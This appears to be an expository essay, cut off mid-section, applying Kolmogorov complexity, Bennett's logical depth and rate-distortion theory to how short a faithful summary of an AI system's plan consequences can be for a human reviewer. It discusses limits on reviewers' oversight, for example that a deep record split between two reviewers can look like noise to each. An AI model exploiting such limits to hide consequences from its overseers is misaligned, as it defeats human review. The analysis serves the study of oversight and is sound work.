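# Logical depth and rate-distortion theory as measures of what a summary of a plan's consequences must lose

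## Plans, consequences and the length of an exact description

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object, such as a computer file, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rate-distortion theory, a part of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, gives the number of bits a message can save when its receiver tolerates errors. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1970s, is the computing time needed to reproduce an object from a short description. All three bear on how short a summary of an AI system's plan can be while remaining faithful. This matters for oversight when a plan has more effects than any person can follow, and the person who must approve or reject it works from a summary.

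Hardly any published work applies these theories to the review of plans. The theorems are old and well established, but applying them to a reviewer requires modelling choices, and different choices can give different answers.

### The plan, the record and the reviewer

A plan is a text or program that determines what the AI system will do. A world model consists of the rules by which the world changes, a starting state and a length of time. Running the plan in the world model produces the consequence record x, a string of symbols listing everything the plan brings about, at a chosen level of detail. A summary is a message, usually much shorter than x. The reviewer reads the summary and approves or rejects the plan.

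Suppose the plan is a new way of running a region's electricity grid, and the record has one entry for each of 1,000,000 households, which is 1 if the household loses power at some point next winter and 0 if it does not. This record takes up 125 kilobytes on a computer, or 400 pages when printed at 2,500 symbols a page.

The example already depends on several modelling choices. The record is finite because somebody picked a level of detail, and an hour-by-hour list of outages would give the same plan a different x. The entries in x are effects predicted by a world model, so if that model is wrong, even a perfect summary of x will mislead. Every entry also counts as one symbol, whether the household is an empty holiday cottage or has someone on a ventilator. Such differences are most of what a reviewer has to consider, but information theory has set meaning aside from the start. Grünwald and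 Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Shannon's founding paper on the meaning of messages: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

In the strictest sense, a summary is "faithful" if a reviewer with a computer and unlimited patience could rebuild x from it without error. No real reviewer needs that much, but the strict case has clear answers, some of them unexpected.

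### Entropy, and why one plan needs something else

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Shannon's entropy extends this to any random source. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to pin down the outcome under the best strategy of questioning, as Grassberger explains in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012). Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses. Labelling the winner takes three bits if every label has the same length. But suppose the horses' chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. A code with short labels for the favourites and long ones for the outsiders then averages two bits a race, and two bits is the entropy. Shannon proved that no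 code from which a receiver can recover the outcomes does better on average, and that some code always comes within one bit.

Entropy, however, is defined for a source, so a single message has none of its own. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, no matter how complex the messages are. One bit is enough for a reviewer who already has both candidate records and only needs to be told which one was sent. But entropy is little use for a plan that nobody has proposed before, because there is no population of similar plans from which to estimate probabilities. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised the same kind of problem when he said that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, and asked how anyone would apply it to a novel.

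### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov's alternative starts from the universal computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described a class of simple abstract machines and showed that one of them can imitate all the rest, given a description of the machine to imitate and its input. Every general-purpose programming language has the same power. Fix one such computer, U, and write |q| for the length of a program q in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts:

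K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

Ray Solomonoff had the idea first, in the early 1960s. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reports that his work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov cited it. Gregory Chaitin reached the definition independently.

A reviewer rarely starts with no knowledge, so the conditional version matters more here. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the computer is also given the string y. Here, y stands for whatever the plan's reviewer already knows. Background knowledge can shorten a description a great deal, and it can lengthen one by at most a fixed amount because a program can ignore y. This amount is written O(1), meaning that it does not grow with x.

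By convention, each program must mark its own end, so that programs can follow one another without separators. A program that simply quotes the household record must therefore also encode the record's length, which takes about 30 bits, so K(x) is at most about 1,000,030 bits plus O(1).

The complexity of a string x depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to a constant. If V is another universal computer, any program for V can be turned into a program for U by adding an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. The same is true with U and V swapped, so the two complexities of x differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on x.

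This works only if we choose the computer before the string. Grassberger observes that anyone who can choose the computer afterwards can build one that prints the desired string on the input "0", so every string would have complexity 1. Similarly, an AI system and a reviewer could agree that "option A" stands for this record, which would shrink the summary to two words but move the million bits into the codebook. A fair measure of the summary therefore needs a convention for reading it that was in place before the plan.

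Whether the constant matters depends on the size of the quantities being measured. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use K to define physical entropy. They consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which two computers' interpreters for each other take up 12 gibibytes, far more than any practical interpreter that they know of. In thermodynamic units, the resulting disagreement is still negligible. In the household example, it would make K useless, because 12 gibibytes is about 100 billion bits, a hundred thousand times the length of the record. Using K at this scale therefore requires another modelling choice, since its values are meaningful only relative to one ordinary programming language, chosen beforehand, and only when the fixed overhead is small compared with a million bits.

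### Most records have no shorter exact description

There are 2^n strings of n bits, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − c bits. Each description yields at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than itself.

For the household record, n is 1,000,000. Fewer than one record in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits, and at most 1 in 2^500,000 can shrink to half its length. The true shares are smaller still, as Bédard notes, because some of the short programs never halt and others produce the same output.

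The argument applies to any fixed rule for reading summaries, in English or in code, and does not depend on computers. The same count holds for an expert reviewer, whatever background knowledge y they have, as long as y was settled before the record. A page of 3,000 eight-bit characters can take at most 2^24,000 forms. If every possible record had a one-page summary, each page would on average stand for at least 2^976,000 records, and a reviewer could not tell from the page which of them it summarized.

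### In a deterministic world, the plan is nearly enough

The count gives all 2^1,000,000 records equal weight. But the effects of plans are not random draws from those records, and in some kinds of world the opposite conclusion holds.

If the world is deterministic, the same plan P, rules R, starting state s and elapsed time t always lead to the same record x, where R also specifies which facts to write down. If a computer can also simulate the world, an exact description of x is easy to build.

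1. Take the shortest programs for P, R, s and t and string them together. Each marks its own end, so no separators are necessary.
2. Put a fixed routine in front that recovers the four items, starts the plan in state s, applies the rules for time t and prints the entries of the record.
3. The result is a program that outputs x, and the shortest program for x cannot be longer than this one.

Hence

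K(x) ≤ K(P) + K(R) + K(s) + K(t) + O(1).

This is a theorem given the assumptions, and physicists know close relatives of it. For a system in state s that evolves under a one-to-one law D, *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) gives K(s) + K(D) as the tightest general upper bound on the complexity of the later state. Ebtekar and Hutter add that if the law and the starting state share no information, complexity cannot fall and can rise by at most the complexity of the law. A deterministic law short enough to write down therefore does not create much information, however long it runs or complicated its results look.

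The four terms differ greatly in size. Time takes very few bits to describe. Ebtekar and Hutter count durations in Planck times, an extremely small physical unit, and find that any duration up to the present age of the universe takes less than 219 bits, apart from a constant. The rules may also be short. The largest term is usually the starting state, which for a grid would cover the condition of every line and transformer, and the weather. In a chaotic system, this term grows with the length of the forecast. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) explains that a forecast of given precision needs only finite precision in the initial conditions, but that nearby starting points drift apart exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each further day of forecast requires one more bit of precision in every quantity that behaves this way, or ninety extra bits per quantity for a ninety-day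 winter.

Now suppose the AI system and the reviewer share the world model, so that R, s and t belong to the background knowledge y. Those terms drop out:

K(x|y) ≤ K(P) + O(1).

If the grid plan is a document of 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, then the plan is itself an exact description of the million-entry record, at most 4 per cent as long as the record. This is consistent with the counting argument, because fewer than 2^40,001 plans are that short, and together they can produce only a vanishingly small share of the possible records.

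Whether the plan is also the *shortest* exact description depends on the record. An elaborate plan that leaves every household with power has an all-zero record, which takes only a few words to describe. But if different plans always leave different records, as they do when the record includes the AI system's own actions, a computer that has x and the world model can try plans one by one until one produces x. The shortest description of x, plus a fixed number of bits for this search, then describes the plan, and the inequality becomes an equality up to O(1). No exact summary is then appreciably shorter than the shortest description of the plan.

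Given this result, K cannot settle how much a summary must contain. The reviewer already had the plan, and asked for a summary because the plan did not make its effects plain. The plan and model together determine whether household 734,211 loses power, yet a person can read both in full without finding out. The reviewer lacks the result of a computation, and K does not account for running time, which Kolmogorov listed as a deficiency in 1965. The result about K does imply that if a plan is deterministic and the reviewer shares the world model, a shortage of bits cannot explain why a summary omits an effect, unless the summary had to be shorter than the plan.

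### Chance events add bits

Few plans run in a world that anyone can model without chance. To extend the bound, let the simulation draw on a string r of coin tosses whenever the rules call for one. The exact description must now include the tosses as they fell:

K(x) ≤ K(P) + K(R) + K(s) + K(t) + |r| + O(1).

Ebtekar and Hutter treat coin tosses in much the same way, as part of a very long deterministic law, and conclude that complexity may rise by up to one bit per coin.

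The length of an exact description depends on the number of independent chance outcomes, which can be far smaller than the number of effects. If one fair toss decides whether a storm cuts off 300,000 households together, the toss adds one bit. If separate equipment failures give each household an independent 1 per cent chance of losing power, the entropy is about 0.081 bits per household, or about 81,000 bits for a record of a million households. A two-part description that Semenov and colleagues discuss for a biased coin comes close to this figure. It states how many entries are 1, which takes about 20 bits, and then gives the record's position in an ordered list of all records with that many 1s. For their coin, on which one side is twice as likely as the other, the description takes about 918,000 bits per million tosses. A fair coin needs a full bit per toss, so the method saves nothing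 over listing the results.

Grünwald and Vitányi show that, for any source whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the average Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is at least the Shannon entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the probability distribution plus O(1). When the distribution is simple, the average of K(x) is therefore close to the entropy.

Modelling chance involves two choices. The first is the level of detail, which affects how random the world looks. Ebtekar and Hutter stress that in classical physics, randomness comes from describing a deterministic system coarsely. Tracking the wear on each transformer in a grid model increases K(s), while leaving the wear out means treating failures as random tosses, which increases |r|. The second choice is whether to describe a single run or the probabilities themselves. Nobody knows how the tosses will fall when the reviewer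 decides, so the record of a run can only come from a simulation. A description of the probabilities can be very short. "Each household has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing power" specifies the entire distribution in one sentence, whereas an exact account of any typical run takes 81,000 bits. For most decisions, the sentence seems more useful than the exact account.

### Zeros, pi and coin tosses

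Three possible household records show what K measures and what it does not measure. The middle column gives the entropy per entry, estimated from the symbol frequencies.

| Record of 1,000,000 entries | Estimated entropy per entry | K(x), leaving out the constant |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | at most about 30 bits |
| The first million binary digits of pi | about 1 bit | at most about 30 bits |
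| A million fair coin tosses | about 1 bit | about 1,000,000 bits, almost certainly |

The 30 bits are needed to state the length. Beyond that, a program for the zeros needs only a loop, and a program for pi needs a formula such as 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Bédard imagines a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit the first ten billion decimal digits of pi. If she encodes them by frequency, she has to treat the ten digits as equally likely and independent, and she needs at least about 3.3 bits per digit however she groups them into blocks. If her receiver has a computer, she can send the formula instead. Grassberger notes that the digits pass as random by every statistical criterion but contain almost no algorithmic information.

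A reviewer would not rank these records by K. "No household loses power" is short, exact and completely informative. "Household i loses power if the i-th binary digit of pi is 1" is just as exact and hardly longer, but a reader cannot tell how any particular street will fare without doing the calculation. The coin-toss record has the highest complexity of the three, yet it is perhaps the easiest to summarize usefully: about half the households lose power, in no pattern. K does not separate structure from noise. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point with a starker pair. A random string of n bits has complexity of about n, and so does a much longer string that lists which programs of fewer than n bits eventually halt, even though the longer string has a very complicated structure.

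### No certificate that a summary is the shortest

Someone who received the pi record without its label would probably take it for coin tosses. Computing K(x) would expose the difference, but no general procedure can compute it.

Suppose a program M computed K for every string. Then another program could go through all strings in order, apply M to each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. M and the few other instructions have a fixed length, and B takes about 2 log₂ B bits to write down, or about 40 bits when B is a million. If B is large enough, the whole program is therefore shorter than B bits. But it prints a string whose complexity exceeds B, which no program that short can do, so M does not exist. Bédard presents the argument as a rigorous form of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase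 that describes the number in nineteen.

K(x) can still be approximated from above. A computer can run every program up to a certain length for a limited time, keep the shortest one that has printed x, then repeat with a higher time limit. The best length found falls towards K(x) and eventually reaches it, but nobody can tell when it has, because some shorter program may still be running. In the household example, if an AI system offers a short exact description of the record, a computer can check it by running it and comparing the output with x. Finding a shorter description would refute the claim that the first was minimal, but proving that claim would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that have not yet stopped.

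Chaitin showed that mathematical proof is also limited. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a threshold, roughly the complexity of the axioms themselves, above which the system cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Bédard suggests that the threshold for ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, might be about 5,000 bits. By the counting argument, a household record made by a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near 1,000,000 bits, but if Bédard's estimate is right, no proof from those axioms could place it above about 5,000. A reviewer who suspects that a seemingly patternless record has a short hidden cause may one day find it, but cannot in general show by searching that none exists.

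## Logical depth: the work a short description leaves to its reader

A reviewer who has the grid plan and the shared world model has a short, exact description of the consequence record, but someone must still run the model to find out which households will lose power. Logical depth measures this remaining work. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from a nearly shortest description of it.

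Bennett developed logical depth to measure organization, the property that living things have and gases or perfect crystals lack. He did not have summaries in mind. The usual physical quantities do not measure organization. For example, *Complexity in the Universe* remarks that a human body is more complex than a vat of nitroglycerine but has less free energy. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure it either, since it is highest for sequences of coin tosses. Some other measures, such as sophistication, count only the bits that describe a string's structure, while logical depth counts computing time.

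Bennett's idea was that an organized object contains evidence of a long history. His early paper *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* informally describes depth as the number of steps "connecting a thing with its plausible origin". To make "plausible" precise, he treats the programs that print a string as competing explanations of it. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he writes that a program that could be s bits shorter contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. The shortest program is therefore the most plausible explanation, and its running time is the length of the most plausible history. *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (Vitányi, 2019) gives the example of a book on number theory. All its theorems follow from a few definitions, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low, but recreating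 the book from those definitions would take a very long time.

### Two definitions

Suppose a universal computer U receives coin tosses in place of a program. The tosses spell out a particular program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so the probability that the computer prints x and halts is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Let P_t(x) be the same sum over only those programs that finish within t steps. Under Bennett's probabilistic definition, x is deeper than t at significance level b if

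P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

Then nearly all the ways a randomly programmed computer could produce x take longer than t. Anyone who claims that x arose faster has to accept a coincidence less likely than tossing b tails in a row.

The other definition counts redundant bits. A program p can be compressed to K(p) bits, so |p| − K(p) of its bits are redundant. The depth of x at level b is the running time of the fastest program for x that has at most b redundant bits:

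depth_b(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(p) + b }.

For example, suppose that only two programs for x matter. One has 100 bits and takes a billion steps. The other has 130 bits, of which 30 are redundant, and takes a thousand steps. At a significance level of 20 bits, the fast program is too redundant to count, so the depth of x is a billion. At 40 bits it counts, and the depth is a thousand. The probabilistic definition gives the same two answers, because the fast program contributes only about 2^(−30) of P(x). *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) proves that the definitions always agree up to a shift of about K(b) bits in the significance level, where K(b) grows roughly as the logarithm of b.

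### Why depth needs a significance level

The definition of depth needs b because the shortest program can be far slower than one that is slightly longer. For example, the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) for pi has an error of about 1/N after N terms, so a program that uses it must add up about 2^1,000,000 terms to get a million binary digits, which no computer will ever do. Other series converge so much faster that a program only a few lines longer can finish the job in seconds on an ordinary computer. If the slow program happened to be the shortest, defining depth as the running time of the shortest program would make pi astronomically deep.

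Depth can fall sharply as b increases. Antunes and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that the largest drop in depth that one more bit of significance can cause, among strings of length n, grows faster than any computable function of n. Their argument has three steps.

1. The running times of shortest programs have no computable bound. If they had one, a computer could run every short enough program for that long, keep the shortest one that printed x, and so compute K(x), which is impossible.
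2. Once b reaches roughly |x| − K(x), a program that simply quotes x counts too, and it runs quickly.
3. Between these two levels, depth falls from an uncomputably large number to a small one in about n steps of one bit each, so at least one of those steps must be enormous.

The proof wrongly assumed that the shortest program for x is the only incompressible one, when a longer incompressible program might exist and run faster. Vitányi acknowledges the error and uses machines that can run backwards to argue that the result still holds. The error does not affect summaries, because the relevant quantity for them is the running time of the fastest description at most b bits longer than K(x), and the three steps of the proof are valid for that quantity. For some strings, a single well-chosen bit can therefore, in principle, save a reader an enormous amount of work. The theorem guarantees only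 that such strings exist, and it gives no reason to expect the records of real plans to be among them.

Depth also depends on the computer. Bennett notes that one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t, so depth is meaningful only up to a polynomial change in running time. He also recommends applying the measure to strings longer than the few thousand bits it takes to program one simple computer to imitate another. By the same reasoning, a significance level of a few dozen bits may reflect the choice of computer more than the string itself.

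### Reading quickly costs length

The second definition gives a bound on summaries. Suppose the depth of x at level b is more than t, and let p be any program that prints x within t steps.

1. Since p is faster than the depth allows, it must have more than b redundant bits: |p| > K(p) + b.
2. The shortest program for p, followed by a fixed routine that runs whatever it receives, prints x. Hence K(x) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of the routine.
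3. Together, |p| > K(x) + b − c.

Every description of x that a reader can unpack within t steps is therefore at least about b bits longer than the shortest one. This theorem is about computers, so applying it to a reviewer means choosing to model that person as a computer with a budget of t steps. The argument also works if the computer has the reviewer's background knowledge y, with K(x|y) in place of K(x).

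In the grid example, suppose the 40,000-bit plan is the shortest exact description of the record for someone who has the world model. Suppose also that the record's depth at a level of 200,000 bits exceeds the time the reviewer has. Then any exact description the reviewer can unpack in time is at least about 240,000 bits long, six times the length of the plan. The reviewer never needs more than about 1,000,030 bits, because that is enough to quote the record, which takes almost no computation to unpack. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, suggests that the length of the description needed within a limited budget of work is one interpretation of the complexity a human observer experiences.

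Two related measures express this trade-off entirely in bits. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Computational depth is the difference K^t(x) − K(x), the number of bits that the time limit adds to the description. (Some authors also use "computational depth" for Bennett's measure.) In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) picture depth as a curve of K^t(x) against t. The curve starts near the length of x, when the program only has time to copy x out, and eventually falls to K(x). A string is deep if the curve is still dropping substantially at very large t.

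The bound shows that a string with depth above t at level b also has a computational depth of at least b − c. Nobody has proved the converse. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013), the link between computational depth and Bennett's probabilistic definition depends on a major open problem, whether −log₂ P_t(x) is always close to K^t(x). The two could differ substantially if a string had no short, fast program but had many long, fast ones whose probabilities added up to a substantial total, which Bennett thought possible.

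Bennett also constructed a string for which a faster program must be longer than the shortest one by about half the string's length. For every string of N bits, take the probability that a randomly programmed computer prints it in fewer than 2^N steps. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 2^(N/2) of the strings can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or above. Let x be the first string, in alphabetical order, whose probability is lower. A program that follows this definition to find x might take a few thousand bits. But any program that prints x in fewer than 2^N steps must be longer than N/2 bits, because a shorter one would by itself give x a probability above 2^(−N/2). If N is 1,000,000, a few thousand bits are enough for a reader with unlimited time, but a reader limited to fewer than 2^N steps needs more than 500,000. Some records therefore have no description that is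 both short and fast to decode, though Bennett adds that finding x by this method would take a physically impossible amount of time and memory.

The shortest description of a deep string is itself shallow. If it had much redundancy, a shorter program could replace it, so it resembles a run of coin tosses. An AI system that compressed its summary as far as possible would give the reviewer something that looked like noise.

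### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of organization to obey what he called a slow growth law. A flask of sterile nutrient solution can turn into a bacterial culture without violating thermodynamics, but not quickly unless somebody adds a bacterium. Logical depth obeys such a law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

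To see why, suppose x has a program p that runs in time t and has at most b redundant bits. Let q be the program of a process that turns x into another string, z, in a further u steps. Running p and then q produces z in about t + u steps. The combined program has |p| + |q| bits, and its complexity is at least K(p) − c because p can be read off from it. It therefore has at most b + |q| + c redundant bits, which gives

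depth at level b + |q| + c of z ≤ t + u,

apart from some overhead for running one program after the other. A short, fast process can thus add little depth. If the process also tosses m coins, the combined program has to include the results, which makes it m bits longer. Except with a probability of about 2^(−k), the results also add at least m − k bits to its complexity, so a deep z requires a very unusual run of tosses.

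In plan review, the law limits how deep a record can be. If the plan and its starting state are both shallow and the AI system simulated the plan in an hour, the record cannot be much deeper than an hour of that machine's computing, at least for a reader who has the world model. But a plan that came from a long search for good settings may itself be deep, and that depth can carry over into the record.

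The law also applies to reading, because rebuilding a record from its summary is also a process. If the record is deep and the reader rebuilds it quickly, the summary must already have been deep. Its writer did the work and left the results in it, much as the added bacterium brings the results of a long evolution into the flask. Sunehag calls such stored results work-reducing information and gives the example of a chess endgame table, which takes a lot of computing to build but very little to consult.

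### Five test records

Five possible household records show how depth differs from complexity.

| Record of 1,000,000 entries | A short exact description | Work to unpack it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | almost certainly none | copying | shallow |
| All zeros | a loop | copying | shallow |
| Binary digits of pi | a good formula | seconds on a computer | modest at most |
| Central column of Rule 30 | the rule and the length | about a trillion cell updates, unless a shortcut exists | modest at most |
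| Which of a million programs halt | the number that halt | no computable limit as the list grows | very deep |

Coin tosses and zeros are at opposite extremes of complexity, but both are shallow. For pi, Bennett says only that a stretch of its digits "has the possibility of being deep". The known fast formulas limit that depth to seconds of computing, but even this is too much work for a person without a computer. At one step a second, a person would need more than thirty years to do the billion steps a computer does in about a second.

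Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Started from a single black cell, it produces a triangle with no obvious pattern, and the central column lists the successive colours of the starting cell. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, calculate that n rows of such an automaton take about n² cell updates, or about a trillion for a million rows. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes. Nobody has ruled out a shortcut, so the figure is only an upper bound on the column's logical depth.

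The halting list has a short description: the number of the million programs that eventually halt, which takes about 20 bits to state. To recover the list, one runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of the length of the list. Bennett contrasts such lists with Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly programmed computer ever halts. The digits of Omega contain the same answers in exponentially fewer bits, but extracting them is so slow that Omega is shallow and random.

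Depth can also disappear when a record is split. Bennett takes a deep string x and a coin-toss string r of the same length, and forms a third string, y, that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Both r and y are random and shallow on their own, but the pair is deep because a simple comparison of the two recovers x. Two reviewers who each examined one half of a record could therefore both see only noise and miss everything that appears when the halves are combined.

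### Long histories and irreducible processes

A long process need not produce a deep result. Old rocks contain isotopes that show their age, but Bennett does not count the rocks as deep if a computer can simulate their ageing quickly. He also describes a reversible automaton whose state becomes deeper for a long time and then becomes shallow again, when too little evidence of its past remains. A year-long simulation of the grid that ends with every household keeping its power leaves a record of zeros, which has minimal depth.

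A process is computationally irreducible, loosely speaking, if nobody can find its later states substantially faster than by running its steps. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea and conjectured that most systems have no general shortcut. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that no predictor can systematically jump ahead, on the principle that natural systems and the people or machines trying to predict them all perform computations with the same maximum sophistication. He also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take only limited effort to work out.

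Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye first tried to define irreducibility through depth, by requiring the nth state of an automaton to have a depth at least on the order of n². They abandoned this definition because the state of some processes is always a single 0 or 1. Such a state, they write, "can neither be complex nor deep", however much work it takes to reach it. Depth is also measured separately for each state, so each could have its own short program, whereas a real shortcut would be one program that works for every n.

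Their final definition concerns a function f, where f(n) is the state after n steps.

1. An enumerating machine for f writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient such machine takes.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes down other data r₁, r₂ and so on, also in order. One fixed program must be able to recover each f(i) from rᵢ, in a time that becomes negligible beside T(i)/i, the average cost of a step.
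3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

From this they prove that no machine computes an irreducible f faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. Adding the recovery program at each stage turns any machine that computes f into an enumerating machine, and the additions take negligible time compared with T(n). If the original machine were much faster than T(n), the enumerating machine would be too, which is impossible.

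Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosens some of the conditions and separates functions that are irreducible at every n from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many. Neither paper proves that any particular function is irreducible. Candidates include Rule 30 and Rule 110, an automaton that can carry out any computation. But a function that looks irreducible may not be. Rule 90 also takes about n² updates to simulate, yet a direct method gives its nth row in about n steps. The 2011 list of candidates includes 2ⁿ written in decimal, although Zwirn (2013) notes for the similar case of 3ⁿ that a machine can multiply 3ⁿ by itself to get 3²ⁿ and skip most of the powers in between.

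Even a proof of irreducibility would not set a minimum length for a summary, because an AI system that has run the simulation can report the result without repeating the steps. The proof would also establish only how the computation needed for prediction grows across all values of n, while a reviewer has one plan and one period to consider.

### From deep consequences to long summaries

No short summary of a plan's consequences can be faithful if the record of them is deep, the reviewer lacks the time to unpack it, the significance level is high, and faithfulness means exact reconstruction. Each of these conditions can fail, so depth alone does not rule out a faithful short summary.

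Depth is hard to establish because, although a simulation gives an upper limit, a lower limit requires proof that no equally simple cause could have produced the same record faster. For physically realistic systems, such proofs face an open question known as P versus PSPACE, which asks whether some problems that need little memory still need a vast amount of time. Most experts believe that they do. If they are wrong, Bennett notes, a more efficient method could predict the outcome of every exponentially long process that runs in limited memory. Exponential effort is enough to prove that a deep string is deep, but it is never possible to prove that a shallow one is shallow. The grid record could well be shallow, because independent equipment failures are a form of coin tossing, which adds length without adding depth.

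The time needed depends on the reviewer's tools and knowledge. Bennett defines depth relative to another string, which can represent what the reviewer already has. For a reviewer with a fast computer and a copy of the simulator, a record may have a depth of only minutes.

A very deep record does not always require a long summary. At a significance level of 1,000 bits, the bound adds only about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, to the shortest description. A page holds about 24,000 bits, so depth alone rules out a one-page exact summary only if the record is still too deep for the reader at about that significance level.

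Exact reconstruction is the condition that fails most often in practice. A reviewer who rebuilt the household record would have a million zeros and ones and would still have to decide whether to approve the plan. If that decision depends only on whether more than 10,000 households lose power, the answer is a single bit. "Print yes" and "print no" are short programs that finish at once, so the answer is shallow however long the AI system took to find it, and the depth bound places no further requirement on the summary.

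Finding a one-bit answer can take an enormous amount of work. Bennett mentions a single particle bouncing around a finitely complicated box. The particle's starting position can be chosen so that it enters a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Sunehag describes a recent case from mathematics, the yes-or-no question of whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that they can, after working for 88 hours and writing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

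A one-bit answer about one plan does not help the reviewer judge the next plan or answer a different question about the same plan. If the function from plans to answers is hard to compute, the reviewer must repeat the work or ask again for each new plan. Sunehag makes a similar distinction between a machine's success on a problem and a method that people can reuse. A summary that answers k separate yes-or-no questions needs at most k bits, but one that lets the reviewer ask about any household must contain enough to reconstruct the whole record, and the depth bound then applies in full.

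## Rate-distortion theory: how many bits a permitted error saves

A reviewer who may ask about any household needs the entire record only if every answer must be right. If some answers may be wrong, the summary can be shorter, and rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits saved. Shannon introduced the idea in 1948 and proved the central theorem in 1959. Like his entropy, the theory applies to random sources and does not account for computing time.

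### Source, reproduction and distortion

The *source* is the random process, with known probabilities, that produces the record X. The AI system, as encoder, sees the record and sends one of M possible summaries, which takes log₂ M bits. The reviewer, as decoder, uses the summary to form a *reproduction* X̂, a reconstruction of the record that may contain errors. A *distortion measure* d(x, x̂) assigns a number to the mismatch between a record and its reproduction. For records of zeros and ones, the simplest choice is Hamming distortion, the share of entries that differ.

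Choosing a distortion measure usually means choosing which aspects of the data are relevant, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Their example is sound compression, where losing inaudible frequencies adds little to the distortion. Hamming distortion treats all entries as equally relevant.

The theory also needs a measure of how much the reproduction reveals about the record. This is the *mutual information*,

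I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X|X̂),

where H(X|X̂) is the average uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who has the reproduction. If the reproduction is always exact, nothing remains and the mutual information is H(X). If the reproduction has no connection with the record, the mutual information is zero.

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose two households each have an even chance of losing power, and the summary has only one bit, or half a bit per household. The AI system can report the first household and leave the reviewer to guess the second, so on average a quarter of the entries are wrong. No one-bit code for two households does better, because one bit allows only two reconstructions, which can exactly match at most two of the four possible records. Each of the other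 records has at least one of its two entries wrong. But for records of many households, the same error rate requires only 0.189 bits per household.

### Shannon's theorem

The figure of 0.189 comes from the rate-distortion function,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all test channels with average distortion at most D.

A test channel is a rule that gives the probability of reproducing each source symbol x as each symbol x̂. The formula takes a minimum because any information the reproduction contains about the record has to pass through the summary, so the shortest summary contains as little of that information as the permitted error allows.

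Suppose the n entries of a record are independent draws from one distribution, and the distortion of the record is the average of the distortions of its entries. Shannon proved that at any rate above R(D) bits per entry, some code keeps the average distortion to D or less once the record is long enough. He also proved that no code with a rate below R(D) can do this for a record of any length.

No code does better, because a message of log₂ M bits carries at most log₂ M bits of information about the record, and the reviewer forms the reproduction from that message alone. Hence log₂ M ≥ I(X; X̂). When the entries are independent, the least mutual information for the whole record is n times the least for one entry, so log₂ M ≥ nR(D).

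To prove that good codes exist, Shannon used a random list.

1. Before anyone proposes a plan, the two parties draw M reproductions at random, using the distribution that the best test channel produces, and each keeps a copy of the list.
2. The AI system compares the record with the list and sends the number of a reproduction within distortion D.
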